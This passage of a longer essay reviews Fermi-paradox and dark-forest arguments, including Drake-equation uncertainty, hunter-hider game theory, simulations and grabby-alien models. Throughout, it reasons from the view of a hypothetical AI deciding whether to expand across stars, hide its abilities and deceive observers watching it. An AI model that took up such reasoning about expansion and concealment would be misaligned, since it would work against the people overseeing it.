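People usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor. The answer is often in the hundreds or more, which makes the silence look like a paradox that needs an explanation such as universal hiding.

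Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using single guesses for uncertain quantities. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* explains the point with a coin. Suppose God flipped it and made ten billion alien civilizations if it came up heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be amazed to find none, because that would just mean the coin came up tails.

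In an example from Sandberg and colleagues, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it.

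Sandberg and colleagues give every factor in the real equation a range. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest. If life can begin only after a molecule of a certain size forms by chance, each extra unit in the molecule makes the event many times rarer, so modest uncertainty about the size becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. They centre the rate on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

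With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but there is a 52 per cent probability that the expected number is below one. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats this as the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. The corresponding probability for the observable universe is 38 per cent. Recombining other researchers' published guesses for each factor instead gives 30 per cent for the galaxy and 10 per cent for the universe.

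These figures count detectable civilizations, so an AI that also counts hidden ones should expect a somewhat lower chance of being alone, though not necessarily much lower. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still got a 41 per cent chance of being alone in the galaxy.

This weakens the usual reason for believing in hidden rivals. If an empty galaxy has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴, even a one-in-a-billion chance that everybody hides looks like the best explanation for the silence, but if emptiness has a probability of about 50 per cent, the silence needs hardly any explanation. A few hiders could still escape notice more easily than a thousand, but that requires civilizations to exist and be rare. A rough calculation from Sandberg and colleagues' ranges gives only about a 6 per cent chance that the expected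 number of civilizations is between one and ten.

They then take silence into account. Finding nobody at 1,000 nearby stars raises their probability that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52 to 53 per cent. Finding no galaxy-wide engineering elsewhere raises it to 66 per cent, if such engineering has an even chance of being possible and one civilization in a hundred achieves it. Finding no sign that anyone has settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6 per cent. But that last figure depends on our being able to recognize settlement, which a hidden rival would try to prevent. A 10 per cent chance that some common cause keeps everybody out of sight lowers the probability to 91 per cent at most.

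Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that Sandberg and colleagues have left out a piece of evidence, namely us. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, including ours, is *n*, the chance that at least one exists is

1 − e⁻ⁿ.

When *n* is below 0.051, this chance is less than 5 per cent. One civilization does exist, so Baak and Snoek exclude values of *n* below 0.051 with 95 per cent confidence. Much of the probability that Sandberg and colleagues assign to our being alone comes from values far below that limit.

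Baak and Snoek rebuilt the earlier model and put the chance that we are alone at 48 per cent for the galaxy and 26 per cent for the universe, somewhat lower than the original figures. Applying the limit lowered these to 32 and 2.4 per cent. The 2.4 per cent is the probability that *n* is below one, which is not quite the probability that we are alone. If *n* were exactly one, there would be a 42 per cent chance that somebody else exists. Most of the change also concerns places too far away for a rival to reach us soon. Within the galaxy, the limit makes it more likely that others exist but leaves about a one-in-three chance that none do.

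The limit depends on treating our existence as something that could have failed to happen. The usual view, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, is that we were bound to find life on our own planet, however rare life is, and so learn nothing from finding it. Baak and Snoek instead follow Daniel Whitmire, who compares our existence to a long run of heads from a coin. To judge whether the coin is fair, we ask how probable those heads were before the tosses, even though we now know they happened. Baak and Snoek accept that philosophers and statisticians still dispute whether the comparison holds.

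The calculations in this section ignore how observers are selected. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist, so applying it would make a populated galaxy more probable.

Neither model specifies how rivals divide between loud and hidden. The table below keeps the worked example's three-to-one ratio and 0.05 chance of missing loud rivals. The last column again assumes a thousand hiders with a 10 per cent chance of a common cause.

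| Source of the prior | Prior for an empty galaxy | Odds of absent to hidden, perfect hiding | Odds of absent to hidden, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 6 to 1 | 60 to 1 |
| Sandberg and colleagues | 0.52 | 4.3 to 1 | 43 to 1 |
| Baak and Snoek | 0.32 | 1.9 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The odds change by a factor of about three between the most and least pessimistic estimates of how common civilizations are, and by a factor of ten between perfect hiding and the common cause.

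### Hiding or nothing

Some astronomers think hiding deserves a much larger share. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) reviewed the proposed answers to the Fermi question in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?* and found only two plausible. Either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us.

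They reach this conclusion by elimination, as Schulze-Makuch explains in Big Think. Interstellar travel cannot be the obstacle, because even a craft as slow as Voyager could reach the nearest stars if its makers waited long enough. The explanations that civilizations always destroy themselves or always stay at home work only if they apply to every civilization in the galaxy's history, which he thinks is unlikely because there may have been a huge number of them.

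The same objection applies to hiding. Different civilizations would all have to follow the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. Astronomers call this assumption the monocultural fallacy. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, quoted in Centauri Dreams, raise this difficulty themselves, along with others such as waste heat and the need to conceal all the inhabited planets in the background. By 2026, Crawford was arguing that hiding also seems incompatible with civilizations being common, and that the optimistic values in the Drake equation are therefore probably wrong.

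Even if the elimination succeeds, it does not determine how to divide the probability between the two remaining answers. In the worked example, eliminating loud rivals left the odds at 6 to 1. Co-authors Crawford and Schulze-Makuch agree about the evidence and the candidates, but Crawford leans towards rarity and Schulze-Makuch towards hiding. They have bet a bottle of whiskey on whether convincing evidence of technology elsewhere will turn up within 15 years.

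The kind of hiding also matters to an AI. Under the zoo hypothesis, the hidden civilizations already know where Earth is and have left it alone, so an AI built here could not hide from them by staying small and would have less reason to try. The probability of the zoo hypothesis should therefore not be treated as the probability of hunters. Schulze-Makuch's case for hiding could be entirely correct and still give little support to dark-forest caution.

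### Hypotheses built to fit the silence

A hypothesis that makes silence certain by definition is suspicious, because anybody can construct one. For example, a believer in loud rivals could say that the galaxy is full of them but that every trace has happened to miss our telescopes. Silence would be certain if that were true, but nobody would take silence as a reason to believe it.

Adding a clause to a hypothesis so that it fits the evidence doesn't make it more probable, because the clause raises the likelihood and lowers the prior by the same factor. In the worked example, loud rivals had a prior of 0.30 and a likelihood of 0.05. Loud rivals whose traces have all missed us have a likelihood of 1, but their prior is only 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.015. The product of prior and likelihood is 0.015 in both cases.

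The prior for hidden rivals has to be lowered in the same way. The prior of 0.10 was for rivals who hide perfectly, which is a much stronger claim than that some rivals would like to hide. If an AI gives a prior of 0.10 to a galaxy of fearful rivals, and a one-in-ten chance to all of them succeeding in hiding, it should give perfect hiding a prior of 0.01. The odds against perfect hiding are then 60 to 1, because the arithmetic is the same as in the common-cause calculation.

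Sober criticises the argument that an intelligent designer must have made the eye. Its defenders can say that the designer wanted the eye to have exactly the features we see and was able to produce them, which makes those features certain under their hypothesis. But a biologist can equally say that natural selection produced an eye with exactly those features. Sober proposes keeping the observation out of both hypotheses and asking how probable it is under each. For the design hypothesis, that requires independent evidence about the designer's goals and abilities. Without it, one would have to average over every possible designer, which nobody knows how to do.

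By this standard, silence counts fully in favour of hidden rivals only if there is some separate reason to think that rivals would want to hide and could. Game theory provides part of such a reason by showing when hiding is advantageous, but it doesn't show how often those conditions hold among real civilizations or how often hiding works. The only technological civilization anyone has studied is ours, which has leaked radio signals for a century and has deliberately sent messages to the stars.

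Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues for taking seriously the idea that aliens are active on Earth now. He thinks advances in biology make it improbable that complex life is rare in the galaxy. He also argues that sceptics who doubt aliens would come here only to hide have not considered all possible alien motives or means. But the motives nobody has considered include some that would lead aliens to show themselves, so a longer list of possible motives need not make silence more likely.

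Sober's restriction on extra assumptions may be too strict. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that it would rule out kinds of everyday reasoning that are clearly valid. Bayes' rule is more lenient, and lets an AI consider the assumption that rivals hide without independent evidence for it, as long as the AI gives the assumption a probability and accepts that hidden rivals are then less probable than rivals in general.

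*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) treats deliberate concealment separately, as the untestable zoo hypothesis, and sets it aside because no calculation can proceed otherwise. This is reasonable for astronomers planning a search, but an AI deciding whether to expand can't do the same, because deliberately hidden rivals are the ones it fears.

Suppose the AI had good reason, from evidence other than the silent sky, to think that all but one in a million advanced civilizations hide successfully. A thousand rivals would then leave the sky silent with a probability of 0.999, so silence would hardly count against them. But it still wouldn't favour hidden rivals over absent ones. Evidence that did would have to be more probable if hidden rivals exist than if nobody does, such as a grain of artificial alloy in lunar soil.

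## Could hunters and hiders all stay out of sight?

Hunters and hiders might share a galaxy for a very long time, but it is harder to see how all of them could stay out of sight. Hunting might keep a galaxy quiet even if civilizations didn't reason alike or enforce silence, because those that failed to hide would be dead.

### Selection by hunters

In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent supposes that life has arisen often, that species from different planets have met fairly often, and that these meetings have often destroyed or silenced one side. Natural selection would then work on a galactic scale, and the typical survivor would be inconspicuous. Some species might hide on purpose, but others might go unnoticed because they lack the curiosity to signal or travel, or because nobody else recognizes them as alive. Kent wrote the paper in 2005, had it rejected by *Science*,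 and posted it online six years later.

On Earth, many successful species live in full view of their competitors. Kent thinks space may be different because inhabited planets are so far apart. Finding one may be very hard unless its inhabitants give themselves away, so the best way to avoid losing a fight may be to avoid being noticed.

Even if hunters and hiders stay out of sight, the hunters' victims are visible until they die. If the nearest hunter is 100 light years from a civilization that starts broadcasting, the signal takes a century to arrive and a strike takes at least another century to come back, so the civilization broadcasts for at least 200 years. If one such civilization arose in the galaxy each year, about 200 would be broadcasting at any time. Our searches would probably miss them if they only leaked radio as Earth does, but hunters with better instruments would detect them.

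It would also take many hunters, or one hunter with many outposts. Suppose the galaxy is a disc 50,000 light years in radius and 1,000 light years thick. Putting every star within 100 light years of an outpost would take nearly two million outposts, even with no overlap between the regions they covered. A few thousand would be enough if the distance could be 1,000 light years, but a new civilization would then have 2,000 years before a strike could reach it. If it spread at a tenth of the speed of light, it could have reached more than 100,000 stars by then, so destroying its home planet would not wipe it out.

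Kent himself raises another difficulty, which is that attacking a conspicuous civilization tends to make the attacker conspicuous. Even if the attack is invisible, distant observers will notice that a loud planet has gone quiet, and may suspect that the attacker now lives there. The attacker could leave the planet's signals running, but then the attack would not make the sky any quieter. It could make the victims appear to have destroyed themselves, but observers would find this less believable if several neighbouring civilizations seemed to do so in quick succession.

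The attacker then has to fear other hunters, who have to fear others in turn. If this fear deters all of them, nobody attacks, and a loud civilization can keep broadcasting safely. Kent avoids this problem by dropping the idea that being loud is always fatal. Some species might attack anyone they see, some might lie in wait for attackers, and some might just keep still. He then claims only that "evolution has very significantly suppressed cosmic conspicuity". This is easier to believe, but it explains less, because the exceptions would still be loud.

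Exposure does not always harm an attacker. Dam constructs a case in which a civilization has two unseen enemies, one strong and one weak, and only the strong one knows where the civilization is. If the civilization does nothing, the strong enemy attacks. If it strikes a neighbour, the weak enemy notices and attacks it before the strong one does. The strong enemy then thinks its target may already be gone and uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the civilization still exists at the start of 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing. The case is contrived, but it shows that Kent's difficulty is a tendency with exceptions.

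### Who does the hunting?

Kent thinks it would be very difficult to build a model that predicted how common each strategy would be. Robin Hanson replies in *On Berserkers* that even an inaccurate model could teach us a lot if it described a self-consistent equilibrium, in which each strategy makes sense given what everybody else is doing. Kent doesn't offer such a model. Hanson also thinks Kent overestimates the value of inhabited planets. He says they might be worth slightly more than uninhabited ones, but a hunter would mainly care about their inhabitants as potential competitors for everything else.

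If that is right, the hunter's motive is puzzling. A civilization that kills to protect its claim to the stars presumably wants to use them, and using them on a large scale would make it easy to detect. If it leaves them alone forever to stay hidden, it has much less to compete for. It might still kill because it fears for its survival, or simply because killing is its aim.

The economist Noah Smith thinks it makes sense to fear a genocidal power but not to become one. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, Smith (2024) asks who is left to do the exterminating if everybody is hiding and nobody builds large structures or powerful ships. Perhaps nobody is, and the silence has another cause. In *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, de Vladar (2012) uses a prisoner's dilemma to model how the universe could be silent without any hunters, because every civilization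 listens and none broadcasts.

Perhaps, instead, the hiders do the hunting when they have to. Kent suggests that a cautious species might destroy a noisy neighbour for fear that it would attract something worse. Several species might hear the same neighbour, and each would prefer that another took the risk. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, apply a game called the volunteer's dilemma to this choice. Suppose that removing the neighbour is worth *v* to each of *N* civilizations and costs *c* to any that strikes. If each strikes with just the probability that leaves all of them indifferent between striking and waiting, then

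chance that nobody strikes = (*c*/*v*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

When the burden of striking is a tenth of the value, the chance that nobody strikes is 1 per cent for two civilizations and close to 10 per cent for a very large number. Adding watchers makes a strike a little less likely, but if the burden is small, somebody will probably strike. This is a reasonable answer to Smith as long as the burden is small. However, the attack in the model is anonymous, which removes the difficulty that worried Kent.

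Hunters might also live off their victims. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) considers self-copying probes that mutate and begin to prey on other probes. It simulates them across a network of stars with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. In the simplest form of these equations, the predators' numbers hold steady when

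number of prey = predators' death rate / birth rate per predator for each prey available.

If there are fewer prey than this, predators die faster than they reproduce and the prey recover. In the simulations, the two populations sometimes rose and fell in turn and sometimes stabilized, but large numbers of prey could persist throughout the galaxy. The paper concludes that predation is at best a weak explanation for the silence. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) cautions that such simple equations are probably incomplete. The equations also don't cover a hunter that kills from fear or by policy, since it wouldn't starve when it ran out of victims.

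### How well can anyone hide?

Dam assumes that anything capable of acting takes up space and is never absolutely cold, so it is detectable in principle even if nobody has detected it. How easy it is to detect in practice depends largely on how much energy it uses. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly one part in 6,000 of the heat that Earth gives off. An AI that used no more energy than humanity does would be very hard to pick out against its planet. An AI that captured one per cent of the Sun's light would give off about 30 million times as much heat as Earth. It could hide its heat only by leaving nearly all of the Sun's energy unused.

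A hunter that lived on so little could still be dangerous. A 1,000-tonne projectile moving at a third of the speed of light carries about 5.5 × 10²¹ joules, the energy of more than a million megatons of TNT. At its present rate, humanity would produce that much energy in about nine years, if none were lost. So a small, quiet hunter could in principle devastate a planet, although it would find it much harder to destroy an AI with machines around thousands of stars.

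Smith's main physical objection to the dark forest idea is that space is mostly transparent, so a hunter needn't wait for anyone to send a message. It could build large telescopes, use its star's gravity as a lens to see mountains and oceans on distant planets, or send probes. By Smith's rough calculation, seeing details one centimetre across from ten light years away would take an array of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit, but a hunter needs far less to tell a living planet from a dead one.

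Oxygen in the air has marked Earth as a living planet for about two billion years, far longer than light takes to cross the galaxy. Any hunter in the Milky Way with a good enough telescope pointed this way has had time to notice. Smith argues that powerful hunters would examine every star and wipe out whoever they found, so the survival of low-tech humans suggests that this isn't happening. A contributor to the forum discussion *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* likewise thinks that hostile, expanding aliens wouldn't wait for a message before striking. It is harder to say how much Earth's survival shows, because only people on surviving planets can consider the question.

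Hiders may also be bad at hiding. In National Geographic, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute suggests that some civilizations might suppress all their emissions while others give themselves away by accident. A civilization that starts to hide only after learning of the danger cannot take back the light and radio waves it has already sent out.

### An exposed planet with hidden machines

An AI on Earth would be in that position. Its machines might be new and still unnoticed, but its planet has been visible since long before there were animals. Whether staying small would protect it depends on what the hunters are looking for.

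In National Geographic, Crawford describes "the nightmare scenario", in which one civilization at some point decided to destroy any planet with life or technology. If that civilization could see Earth, it would have had a reason to attack long before anyone built a computer, and nothing the AI does now would remove that reason. The AI might survive by moving its machines elsewhere, but staying small on Earth would not help.

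Other hunters might tolerate life and strike only when they see dangerous technology. This would explain why they have left Earth alone for so long. But they would have to watch living planets closely, including Earth, perhaps with a probe nearby. The AI would have to hide its abilities from observers already watching it, while the humans around it made no effort to hide. Shostak says people have never given the slightest thought to turning off their radars. The AI also wouldn't know what the observers counted as dangerous, so it might stay small for a million years to remain below a threshold that humans had already passed.

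Caution would work best against hunters that can strike across interstellar space but respond only to something conspicuous. A hunter that can build an interstellar weapon could presumably also build a large telescope, but with millions of living planets to check, it might not study any of them closely. It might instead survey the whole sky for waste heat, which takes less effort. Such a survey would detect an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors but miss one that used little energy. When the AI estimates how much protection hiding gives, it should count only hunters like these and any closer watchers it thinks it could deceive.

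### When fear is a reason to strike

If frightened civilizations had good reason to strike whoever they found, hiders would become hunters even if none of them started out hostile. Changkun works out when this happens for two civilizations that have located each other.

Let *r* be the probability that the other side strikes, *q* the probability that a strike succeeds, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of striking. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds, so

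expected loss from waiting = *r* × *q* × *M*.

If it strikes first and succeeds, it is safe. If it fails, the target learns where it is and strikes back, again succeeding with probability *q*. So

expected loss from striking = (1 − *q*) × *q* × *M* + *K*.

Striking is better when the loss from waiting is larger. Dividing both sides by *qM* gives the condition

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

When extinction is far worse than the cost of a strike, the last term almost vanishes, and the threshold is about 1 − *q*. If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, a civilization should strike first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 30 per cent. If they succeed 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 5 per cent. Treating extinction as even worse can't lower the threshold further, because retaliation after a failed strike would then count as worse too.

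A small doubt need not grow until each side is certain that the other will attack, as a common version of the chain of suspicion holds. Suppose that 10 per cent of civilizations strike no matter what, and that the rest are peaceful and strike only if the chance of being attacked is above a threshold of 30 per cent. A peaceful civilization that fears only the 10 per cent will wait. Its neighbour can work this out and will wait too, so the fear stays at 10 per cent. Fear escalates if it starts above the threshold, or if thresholds vary so much that some civilizations will strike at almost no provocation. Even with a shared threshold and a low initial fear, if more than about 22 per cent of the peaceful civilizations were striking for whatever reason, the total chance of attack would pass 30 per cent and the rest would do better to strike too.

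A hider that has found somebody who hasn't found it usually has little to gain by striking, because the chance that they will attack it is close to zero for now. A failed strike would also reveal it. The hider has a good reason to strike only if it expects the other side to find it later or become much stronger.

The formula also leaves out third parties. Dam gives an example in which a neighbour is certain to keep attacking and a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. If no unseen party acts, striking is clearly better. Over two further steps, striking remains better whatever else the civilization believes, as long as it puts the probability of an unseen party acting at no more than 44.5 per cent. Over 200 steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, the right choice depends on what the unseen parties would do, which the civilization cannot find out in advance.

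### Two simulated forests

Changkun also built two simulations, which go some way towards the self-consistent model that Hanson asked for. One tests which habits survive under natural selection. A hundred civilizations have fixed random positions on a surface without edges, and each inherits whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes those it finds. A tenth are hostile and strike whatever they find, regardless of what they inherited. Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed 70 per cent of the time. A failed strike reveals the attacker to its target, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everybody else. When a civilization dies, a survivor's offspring replaces it, occasionally with mutations. Survivors with many peaceful contacts have the most offspring.

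Changkun ran this 12 times for 3,000 steps. Broadcasting fell from 70 per cent of civilizations to at most 5 per cent in every run, while the inherited habit of striking fell to at most 2 per cent. At these settings, striking would be safer for two civilizations that had found each other, but usually only one had found the other. Strikers therefore mostly killed civilizations that hadn't found them, and lost more through retaliation and exposure than they gained by removing the occasional threat.

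In Changkun's model, striking persisted only when 30 per cent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and third parties could not see the strikes. Under those conditions, between 15 and 85 per cent of the non-hostile civilizations struck in 11 of the 12 runs. When no civilizations were hostile and there was enough to gain from contact, most kept broadcasting.

At the original settings, the quiet state also persisted in runs ten times as long. But the simulation assumes that hunters exist. Hostility isn't one of the inherited traits, so selection can't eliminate it, however badly hostile civilizations do. The inherited tendency to strike nearly disappeared. If hostility were inherited too, it might also disappear, and broadcasting might then return. The simulation is therefore good evidence that hiding would spread among hunters of this kind, but it doesn't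 show that the hunters would last.

In the other simulation, civilizations appear at random times and places, start small, and expand their territory as they become more capable. Larger ones are easier to find even when they hide, and any civilization may suddenly become five times as capable. A strike is more likely to succeed if the attacker is much stronger than its target. Each civilization begins by believing that almost no civilization strikes, then learns from what happens to others it has found. It hides or strikes according to Changkun's formulas, adjusted for differences in strength and for the risk of exposure.

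Here, non-hostile civilizations struck 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, but only 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Only about 13 per cent of newcomers survived for 100 steps, and most died before they had found anyone. The table shows the share of the civilizations they found that non-hostile civilizations struck, as the median of 12 runs.

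| Setting | Share struck |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in capability | 18% |
| Strikes more visible to others | 14% |
| Civilizations never change their first beliefs | 14% |
| Strikes cost 100 times as much | 1% |

Hunting can happen without malice, but only if strong civilizations lose almost nothing by striking. At the original settings, the loss from making a strike is one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction. When Changkun gave every civilization the same fixed strength, there were no pre-emptive strikes, 87 per cent of newcomers survived, and about 160 civilizations were alive at a time instead of about 20.

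Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, as Dam reports, a strong civilization may attack a growing one if it expects to be overtaken and can't be sure of the other's intentions. But everyone's location is common knowledge and attacks take effect at once, so the model can't show whether a strong civilization could stay hidden.

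The simulation with growth is more worrying for a young AI, which would be one of the weak newcomers. But most of the newcomers died while broadcasting, and an AI that knew the argument could hide from the start. Neither simulation includes alliances, movement between stars or cosmic distances. A civilization can enlarge its territory but can't scatter outposts that would survive its destruction, so neither simulation tests the main reason to think expansion might bring safety. Changkun says the results are illustrations, not evidence about the universe.

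Even in these simulations, some civilizations broadcast. In the simulations with selection, up to five of the hundred civilizations were still broadcasting at the end of a run. In those where civilizations reason and grow, about a tenth of the established ones broadcast, and newcomers start out broadcasting. In a galaxy with thousands of civilizations, those proportions would leave hundreds that anyone with sensitive enough receivers could hear.

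### What one neighbour would imply

*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) uses a two-player model of the Cold War to warn that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack each other out of distrust. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) replies that there would almost certainly be more than two players.

If civilizations were rare, finding one nearby would be a remarkable coincidence. A sphere of radius 100 light years takes up only about one part in two million of the galactic disc described above. If civilizations are spread evenly, finding one within that distance suggests that the galaxy contains around two million. The estimate is very rough, since it rests on a single case, and it fails if civilizations cluster or the neighbour is another civilization's colony. But Jebari and Asker's general point seems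 right, that one close neighbour would be evidence of many others we hadn't seen.

They then argue that something must be keeping all these civilizations from attacking us. Jebari suggests in National Geographic that a galactic empire might keep the peace, or that attacking across interstellar distances might be very difficult. If both sides reason this way, each will think an attack unlikely. Changkun's *r* may then fall below the threshold, in which case both do better to wait.

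Jebari and Asker don't specify what restrains civilizations from attacking. An empire or the difficulty of attack might protect a loud civilization as well as a quiet one. But if others have left Earth alone only because they haven't noticed any technology here, the protection would end when the AI became conspicuous. An AI looking at a silent sky hasn't found a neighbour, so it lacks the evidence they start from. If it fears a crowded galaxy anyway, it has to assume that whatever has restrained the others so far would fail once the AI started to expand.

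## Could fast-expanding rivals exist without our seeing them?

Fast-expanding rivals could exist without our seeing them, even if they did nothing to hide. If they spread at nearly the speed of light and are still far away, the first light from their expansion may not have reached us yet.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) present the best-known model of such rivals in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They define a *grabby civilization* as one that expands fast, lasts, visibly changes its territory and prevents others from arising there. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe.

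### Why the sky can look empty

Suppose that space is static and that a civilization began expanding at speed *v* some time *t* ago. Its light now fills a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light, and its territory fills a smaller sphere of radius *vt*. Only observers between the two surfaces can see the civilization coming. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so they occupy a fraction

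1 − (*v*/*c*)³

of the region that the light has reached. Everyone further out sees nothing yet, and everyone further in already lives in the civilization's territory. For an observer at distance *d* from where the expansion began, the warning time between the first light and the arrival is

*d*/*v* − *d*/*c*.

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already worked out how likely an observer is to see nobody at all. An observer in untouched space knows that no expander started at any place and time from which it would have arrived by now. The places and times from which an expander would be visible but still on its way make up a region (*c*/*v*)³ − 1 times as large. If expanders start at random and control a share *h* of the universe, the first region has a chance of 1 − *h* of containing no starts. As Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, shows, it follows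 that

chance of seeing nobody = (1 − *h*)^((*c*/*v*)³ − 1).

This formula also holds in an expanding universe, because the stretching of space affects the light and the civilization alike. The table assumes that expanders control half the universe and that we would notice any whose light had reached us.

| Expansion speed | Share of the lit region still untouched | Warning from a billion light years away | Chance of seeing nobody |
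|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 88% | 1 billion years | 0.8% |
| 0.9*c* | 27% | 111 million years | 77% |
| 0.99*c* | 3% | 10 million years | 98% |

The last column gives the likelihood of silence. If rivals expand at half the speed of light, silence is strong evidence against a half-filled universe, but at 0.99*c* it is almost no evidence. The likelihood of silence passes 50 per cent at about 0.79*c*.

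In the worked example with absent, loud and hidden rivals, loud rivals had a prior probability of 30 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. Suppose that 5 of those 30 percentage points belong to rivals that expand at 0.99*c* and control half the universe. After the AI takes silence into account, the probability of these expanders rises from 5 to about 6.4 per cent, while that of the other loud rivals falls from 25 per cent to less than 2.

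These figures hold only if we can recognize an expander whose light has reached us. In *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a visible one would almost always look huge, and would look small only if we caught it soon after its first light arrived. A commenter there calculated that a civilization expanding at 0.77*c* would look smaller than the full Moon for only about the first 1.2 per cent of the warning time. A bigger telescope would therefore add little if the territory were obvious.

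We might not notice a fast-expanding civilization even if it were visible. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, ask what fraction of visible expanding civilizations current data would reveal, but do not settle the question. If civilizations expanded at half the speed of light and we would notice only one in ten of the visible ones, the chance of noticing none would be about 62 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if we would notice them all.

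Surveys of nearby galaxies do little to rule out the fastest rivals. The typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' search for waste heat is about 270 million light years away. A civilization starting there and expanding at 0.9*c* would be visible to us for only 30 million years before it arrived. We would see it now only if it had started between 270 and 300 million years ago. If it had started later, we would see nothing yet, and if it had started earlier, we would already be in its territory.

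### Why our date looks early

The geometry shows that fast expanders could exist. Hanson and colleagues think they do, because humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe.

Their argument uses a model of evolution that Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. In Carter's model, life has to pass through several *hard steps* before it can produce observers like us. Each is so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time *T* is about *T*/*a*. If *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance that they all happen within *T* is about

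*Tⁿ* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*).

For example, if two steps each took 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 800 would complete both within 5 billion years. Doubling the time available would quadruple the chance.

Cancer researchers use the same mathematics. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, which is very unlikely for any one cell. But a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer.

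With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce observers, provided the chance is still small. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If planets around these stars can support advanced life, most advanced life should appear in the distant future. According to Hanson and colleagues, if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, less than 1 per cent of advanced life would appear as early as we did, for almost any number of hard steps. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, the share is below 11 per cent with six hard steps.

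A commenter at Overcoming Bias gives a simpler explanation, that perhaps only Sun-like stars produce civilizations and we may not be early compared with other life around them. Hanson and colleagues reply that small stars are so numerous and long-lived that, for this to work, they would have to be almost useless for life, not just somewhat worse. Their planets may suffer from flares, or always keep one side facing the star, but ocean worlds might avoid most of these problems. Nobody has found life on any of these planets, so both answers remain possible.

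Hanson and colleagues' own explanation is that grabby civilizations create a deadline. If these civilizations fill the universe over the next several billion years, no one can arise in empty space after that. Anyone in untouched territory must therefore have appeared before the deadline, even if small stars would have supported life for trillions of years more.

### Three numbers and the data behind them

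To turn this explanation into a model, Hanson and colleagues need three numbers: how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time, how often such civilizations arise, and how fast they expand.

The steepness comes from the number of hard steps. If a planet completes all *n* steps within its habitable time, the steps tend to divide that time into *n* + 1 roughly equal parts, however hard each one is. Earth's habitable time is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That suggests

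5.4 / 1.1 − 1 ≈ 3.9 steps.

But life seems to have begun about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and with that figure the same calculation gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate for the power of time in the model and consider anything from three to 12 plausible. This power applies to whole galaxies, so it can differ from the number of steps on Earth.

Hanson and colleagues use humanity's current date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise. They assume that humanity has some chance of starting to expand within about ten million years, and that it would be as likely to come early as late in the order of grabby civilizations. If the average rate were much higher or lower, now would be an unusual time to start. The estimate works even if humanity never expands. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity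 by how high one could jump, without actually jumping. But the estimate does depend on treating our date as typical, and philosophers dispute when observers may reason this way.

Hanson and colleagues conclude from the empty sky that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very hard to reconcile with our seeing nobody, especially if the power is high.

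From these numbers, they estimate that each grabby civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, neighbouring civilizations would start roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) likewise puts the distance to such civilizations at about a billion light years.

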